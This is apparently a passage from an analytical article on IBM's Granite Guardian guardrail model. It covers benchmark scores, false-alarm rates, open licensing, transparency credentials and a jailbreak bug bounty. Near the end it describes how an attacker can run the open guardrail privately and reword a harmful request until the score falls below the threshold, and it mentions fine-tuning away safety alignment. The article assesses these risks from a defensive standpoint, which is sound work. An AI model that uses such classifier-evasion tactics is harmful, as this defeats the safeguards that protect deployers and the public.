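Deployers now have many open guardrail models to choose from. *TRACE* (2026) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Nvidia's NemotronGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, among others. Guardian still has an advantage over most of them because it can apply a category that the user defines, though NemotronGuard and YuFeng-XGuard can too. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million, far more than Guardian.

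*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Guardian and other guardrails on cases based on the EU's AI Act. The 3-billion-parameter Guardian had an average F1 of 0.679 and the 5-billion-parameter version 0.633. Both clearly beat WildGuard, which scored 0.566, and Amazon's Bedrock guardrail, which scored 0.283. But an F1 of 0.679 still means many misses, false alarms or both.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), by the makers of a competing model, leaves Guardian out but uses four of the same public datasets as IBM. A rough comparison is therefore possible, with F1 multiplied by 100 and rounded:

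| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 78 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 86 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text | 79 | 87 | 82 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 83 | 81 | 76 | 97 | 84 |
| WildGuard 7B | 71 | 72 | 89 | 100 | 83 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 69 | 69 | 91 | 100 | 82 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51 | 74 | 68 | 98 | 73 |

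IBM produced the scores in the first row and a rival produced the others, possibly using different samples from the same datasets, so a gap of two or three points means little. Guardian appears to be level with the best open models of late 2025 at detecting harmful English prompts, and well ahead of Llama Guard 4.

Qwen3Guard has two rows because it labels some text "controversial", a category between safe and unsafe. The strict setting counts controversial text as unsafe, and the loose setting counts it as safe. Neither setting is better on every dataset, because the datasets' labellers used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

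Models with similar F1 scores can still differ greatly in how often they flag harmless text. *Exstill* (2026), also by the makers of a rival guardrail, reports that their 4-billion-parameter model and Qwen3Guard 4B scored within a point of each other at detecting harm. But their model flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless items, less than half Qwen3Guard 4B's rate. Granite Guardian was not in that test either.

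### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Benchmarks usually contain a large share of harmful items, but most requests to a company's assistant are harmless. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a guardrail catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would correctly flag 45 requests and wrongly flag about 498. Only about one alert in twelve would be right, even though those rates make the guardrail look accurate.

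Guardian 3.0 did worse than this illustration in IBM's tests. The paper reports how much harm the 8-billion-parameter model caught at three fixed false-alarm rates, which give these results for the same 10,000 requests:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 34 | 995 |
| 1% | 29% | 15 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 4 | 10 |

Llama Guard 3 did slightly better at the 1% rate, catching 32%. The models may do better on real traffic, because some of the benchmarks' harmless items were written to look suspicious. IBM has not published the same breakdown for version 4.1, and that version's similar F1 score gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

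A comparison by Artificial Analysis, made in partnership with Nvidia, plots how much harmful content each model catches against how much harmless content it allows, because a model that does better on one often does worse on the other. A deployer has to run Guardian on its own traffic to choose a balance between the two. A small team could review 543 alerts, but blocking them automatically would turn away 498 people with legitimate requests. Agents make false alarms more likely because one task can involve several checks. If a task involves twelve checks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 11% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

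### Conditions of use

IBM's researchers trained and tested Guardian only on English, so its GuardBench results in four other languages are encouraging but don't replace a company's own tests. They say deployers should use it only with the prescribed template and yes-or-no output, because anything else may produce unexpected or harmful text, and must test custom criteria themselves. Like the models it checks, Guardian is also exposed to adversarial inputs. Padhi and colleagues add that it often lacks the context to judge a message, since whether words are harmful can depend on the setting.

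IBM Research also recommends the main Guardian models for assessment, monitoring and spot-checking, where moderate speed and cost are acceptable. Soule described a larger role to Practical AI, in which Guardian monitors every input and output. For stricter speed and cost requirements, IBM recommends much smaller models in its documentation, such as a 38-million-parameter filter for hate, abuse and profanity. That filter is fast enough to check more of the inputs and outputs, but it can't check groundedness or function calls.

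## How do open guardrails fit IBM's message of trust?

IBM gives Granite Guardian away, even to companies that use a competitor's model, and Soule presents that openness as a reason to trust IBM.

### The case for openness

Soule told Practical AI that IBM released Granite's weights partly because it saw open source as a "far more responsible environment" for developing the technology. She said little to support this at the time, but in October 2025 she told RedMonk that open development attracts a diversity of thought that closed labs lack. This mainly suggests that open development produces better technology. The diversity makes development more responsible only if some outsiders look for faults and IBM fixes what they find.

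The second decision was to license Granite under Apache 2.0. IBM chose this licence because it is widely used, easy to understand and puts no restrictions on what customers build. A company that spends months adapting Granite keeps full rights in the result. Google and Meta wrote their own licences for Gemma and Llama, and Soule acknowledged that a developer might want to address the risks of language models that way. Apache 2.0 does nothing to make anyone act safely, since it has no list of banned uses and doesn't require anyone to run a guardrail.

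Soule also relies on documentation. At the Granite 3.0 launch, she said IBM had published a technical paper and a responsible use guide that outlined every training dataset and how IBM had curated it, so that customers would know what they were building on. IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* is for executives, product managers and developers, and covers safety choices, tools for reducing risk and the models' energy use. For Granite 4.0, IBM also released machine-readable information about the models and datasets. Companies can use it to compare models and check that those in production meet their internal policies, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*.

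Customers can't inspect all of the data that went into Granite. In 2025, IBM told researchers at Stanford University that it names its datasets but that licensing restrictions prevent it from distributing the data. Some of the datasets that IBM curated itself aren't public at all.

### What IBM gains

Soule acknowledges that other developers made guardrail models before IBM did. She treats this as an advantage of open source, where companies can build on each other's ideas.

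Giving the models away fits how IBM already makes money. Much of its business is built around Red Hat, which offers open-source software with the guarantees big companies want. Similarly, Granite's weights are free, and IBM sells related products and services, including consulting and hosting on its watsonx platform. Soule said IBM Research, which develops the models, doesn't have its own profit-and-loss account, so Guardian doesn't have to earn anything directly.

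Guardian's compatibility with competitors' models makes commercial sense because IBM expects its customers to use those models. Soule told RedMonk that IBM sees small Granite models working alongside larger ones from Mistral, Anthropic and others. If Guardian worked only with Granite, it would leave the most powerful model in such a system unchecked, and IBM would have less to offer a company that had already chosen OpenAI. The free guardrail can therefore improve safety while introducing IBM to a competitor's customers. IBM benefits as soon as a company adopts Guardian, even though the company must also test the guardrail and act on its alerts to become safer.

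### Stanford's transparency score

The best-known credential in IBM's trust message is its score of 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, with one point for each adequate answer. IBM's score, for Granite 3.3, is the highest in the index's three editions. The runner-up in 2025, the AI company Writer, scored 72, and the average was 41. IBM has no score yet for Granite 4, because the December 2025 edition is the latest on the official results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

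The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company can earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information, as some of IBM's answers show:

| Question | IBM's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How much do safety measures in training reduce risk? | IBM doesn't measure risk before applying them | 1 |
| How much do people use the model? | IBM has no data on outside use | 1 |
| What safety score must a model reach before release? | An average of 0.8 on AttaQ | 1 |
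| How much does the training data overlap with the test data? | IBM didn't measure this for Granite 3 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues count IBM among only three companies that disclose how well their safety measures work, but IBM gave no measurement. It explained that a model isn't suitable for the usual benchmarks until after safety alignment training. That may be a good reason, but buyers still can't tell how much Granite's safety alignment achieves.

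On IBM's podcast in October 2025, Soule criticised OpenAI for a similar omission. OpenAI had announced a 65% reduction in harmful responses in sensitive conversations. According to the transcript in Learning Library's *Halloween AI Roundup*, she objected that OpenAI hadn't given the original rate, so listeners couldn't tell how large the problem had been. She was right, and IBM's own 0.03% jailbreak rate also lacks a baseline.

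The release threshold is a more substantial disclosure, because IBM says it will hold back any model that misses it. But AttaQ is IBM's own benchmark, and the threshold is an average across seven categories of harm, so six categories at 0.85 could make up for a seventh at 0.50. This didn't happen with the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model, whose scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87.

The index also scored Granite rather than Guardian. IBM earned three points for stating that it had acquired no new human-generated data, although it had paid people to label about 10,000 examples for Guardian.

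The score is still useful to a buyer. A company worried about pirated training data can find out which sources IBM licensed and how it filtered web pages. Open weights alone don't provide this information. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies selling to businesses disclose more because business customers take on some of the model's risks and want assurances. IBM owes its score much more to its documentation than to its licence, since releasing weights is worth only one point. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their weights but scored 26 and 32, while Writer came second with a closed model.

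### Certification, indemnity and signatures

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including assigning responsibility and assessing risks. IBM's trust page correctly describes the certificate as covering the management system behind Granite. Soule was less exact when she told RedMonk that the Granite 4.0 models are "all ISO 42001 certified". The auditor, Schellman, had direct access to the training data and could check whether IBM had suitable procedures and followed them. The certificate doesn't establish that Granite's answers are correct or that Guardian catches any particular share of jailbreaks. It was still unusual, since Anthropic was the only other certified model developer Soule knew of in October 2025.

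The indemnity is a promise to protect customers from copyright claims over material that Granite might reproduce, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. IBM told the Stanford researchers that the protection has no upper limit but applies only to customers who use the models through watsonx. Someone who downloads the same model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gets the Apache licence but no indemnity. Even on watsonx, protection against copyright claims wouldn't help a company whose assistant promised an employee twenty weeks of parental leave instead of sixteen.

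IBM also signs its Granite language models. It uses a secret key to create a signature for the model's files, and a customer's software can check the files against that signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the files. This is useful for an open model because anyone can upload a tampered copy. A valid signature shows only that the files came from IBM and haven't changed, so a signed model can still write a harmful answer. If a customer fine-tunes Granite, IBM's signature won't match the new weights. IBM still calls model signing experimental.

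### The bug bounty

Unlike IBM's other credentials, its bug bounty tests how the system behaves under attack. IBM hired HackerOne, a security company, to recruit outside researchers and reward them for successful jailbreaks. IBM Research set the total rewards at up to $100,000, and IBM told the Stanford researchers that this was for the first year. The pool is small compared with the $10 million IBM says it spent building its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model.

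Only invited researchers can take part in the programme. It initially covers harmful responses that get past Guardian, and IBM planned to exclude commonly reported attacks so that researchers would look for new ones. IBM already had a programme for reporting harmful responses from its products, but that one excluded adversarial attacks.

Guardian was on from the first day because IBM expects companies to deploy Granite with guardrails. IBM Research saw little use in jailbreaking Granite alone with attacks that Guardian could already stop. HackerOne says the aim is to imitate real business conditions. This is a sensible way to test Soule's layered system, because every successful attack is a case that both Granite and Guardian missed. But it can't measure how often the system fails in normal use, because researchers look for weaknesses instead of sending a representative sample of requests.

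IBM planned to use the attacks to generate training data for future Granite models. It doesn't appear to have published any results, such as how many attacks succeeded or what kinds they were. Even published results wouldn't cover false alarms, because the programme is designed to find jailbreaks.

### What the deployer has to do

Granite and Guardian are separate downloads, so a company that installs only Granite gets a model with safety alignment but no second check. IBM has no data on outside use, even from watsonx, so it generally can't see whether a customer has added Guardian or how often it fails.

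A deployer that adds Guardian still has to choose which risks to check for, what threshold to set and how to respond to alerts, because IBM's built-in criteria can't cover every business's needs.

IBM's consultants run workshops to help clients with these decisions. IT Brew's *Want an agent?* describes a meeting in Manhattan on 12 June 2025 where they discussed a service like Gatorade's, which lets customers design a water bottle by describing "anything you can imagine". Without safeguards, a customer could ask for an offensive design and get it. Manish Goyal, a senior partner at IBM Consulting, recommended checking that both requests and results suit customers and the brand. The system should reject bad requests before they reach the language model.

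Guardian could do part of this job. Its built-in categories would cover requests for sexual or violent designs, but probably not for a competitor's logo, so the company would have to write a criterion for that. Guardian checks text, so it could screen the customer's description but not the finished picture, which would need an image filter or a human reviewer.

The company would then have to set a threshold. A low one might block a pirate with a sword, while a high one might let through a design that embarrasses the brand. The service could send flagged designs to an employee for review. Bottles take time to print, so a short delay would matter less than it would in a live chat.

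For the detailed exercise, Goyal and his colleague Phaedra Boinodiris used a different example, a hotel that wants an AI concierge in its rooms. The client first lists everyone the system could affect, from a child staying at the hotel to a restaurant owner whose data the system contains. The team then considers possible benefits and harms and votes on "baseline", "enhanced" or "vigilant" safeguards. For monitoring, baseline could mean basic security logs, while vigilant could mean a live dashboard that detects unusual activity. The levels differ in cost, so the client decides how much safety to pay for. Finally, the team presents its plan to the company's AI council.

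Soule also thinks risk depends on how a company uses a model. In the same October 2025 podcast episode, IBM's *Anthropic’s TPU move and NVIDIA’s Starcloud*, the panel discussed a proposal for insuring AI systems. She called insurance for general models "very naive" because so much of the risk is "use case specific". She also doubted that outside insurers could assess the risk as well as the models' developers, and gave IBM's indemnity as an example of a developer offering its own protection. But that indemnity is for copyright claims, so a deployer can't count on it to cover the damage if Guardian misses a threat or approves a wrong function call.

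### Attackers can download Guardian too

Publishing a guardrail also gives attackers a copy to practise on. An attacker can run Guardian privately, try hundreds of versions of a request and read the score for each. If a question about unlocking someone's phone scores 0.60, the attacker can keep rewording it until the score falls below 0.5, then send only that version to a company's assistant. With a closed guardrail, the attacker must test against a live service, where the operator can limit the number of attempts and may notice the pattern.

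A deployer can make this harder by changing the default settings. The attacker may not know which guardrail the deployer uses, what criteria it has written or where it has set the threshold. The reworded request must also get the main model to give a harmful answer, and that answer must pass any output check.

Openness also helps defenders. GuardBench and Poly-Guard ran their own tests of Guardian and published the scores. Such tests don't require open weights, since Poly-Guard also covered Amazon's closed guardrail, but open weights let researchers examine the model itself as well as its answers. When someone finds a flaw, IBM can train a better version, but companies that have already downloaded Guardian have to install the new version themselves.

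For many companies, the more practical benefit is running the checks on their own machines. An employer can screen personnel records and employees' complaints without sending them to another vendor. Soule told RedMonk that developers also value being able to try a model on a laptop without paying for each use.

Guardian can help a willing deployer deal with hostile users and a fallible model, but neither Guardian nor open testing of it can protect the public from a deployer who leaves it out. A careless company may skip Guardian to save money. A person who wants harmful text can run Granite alone and use fine-tuning to weaken its safety alignment.
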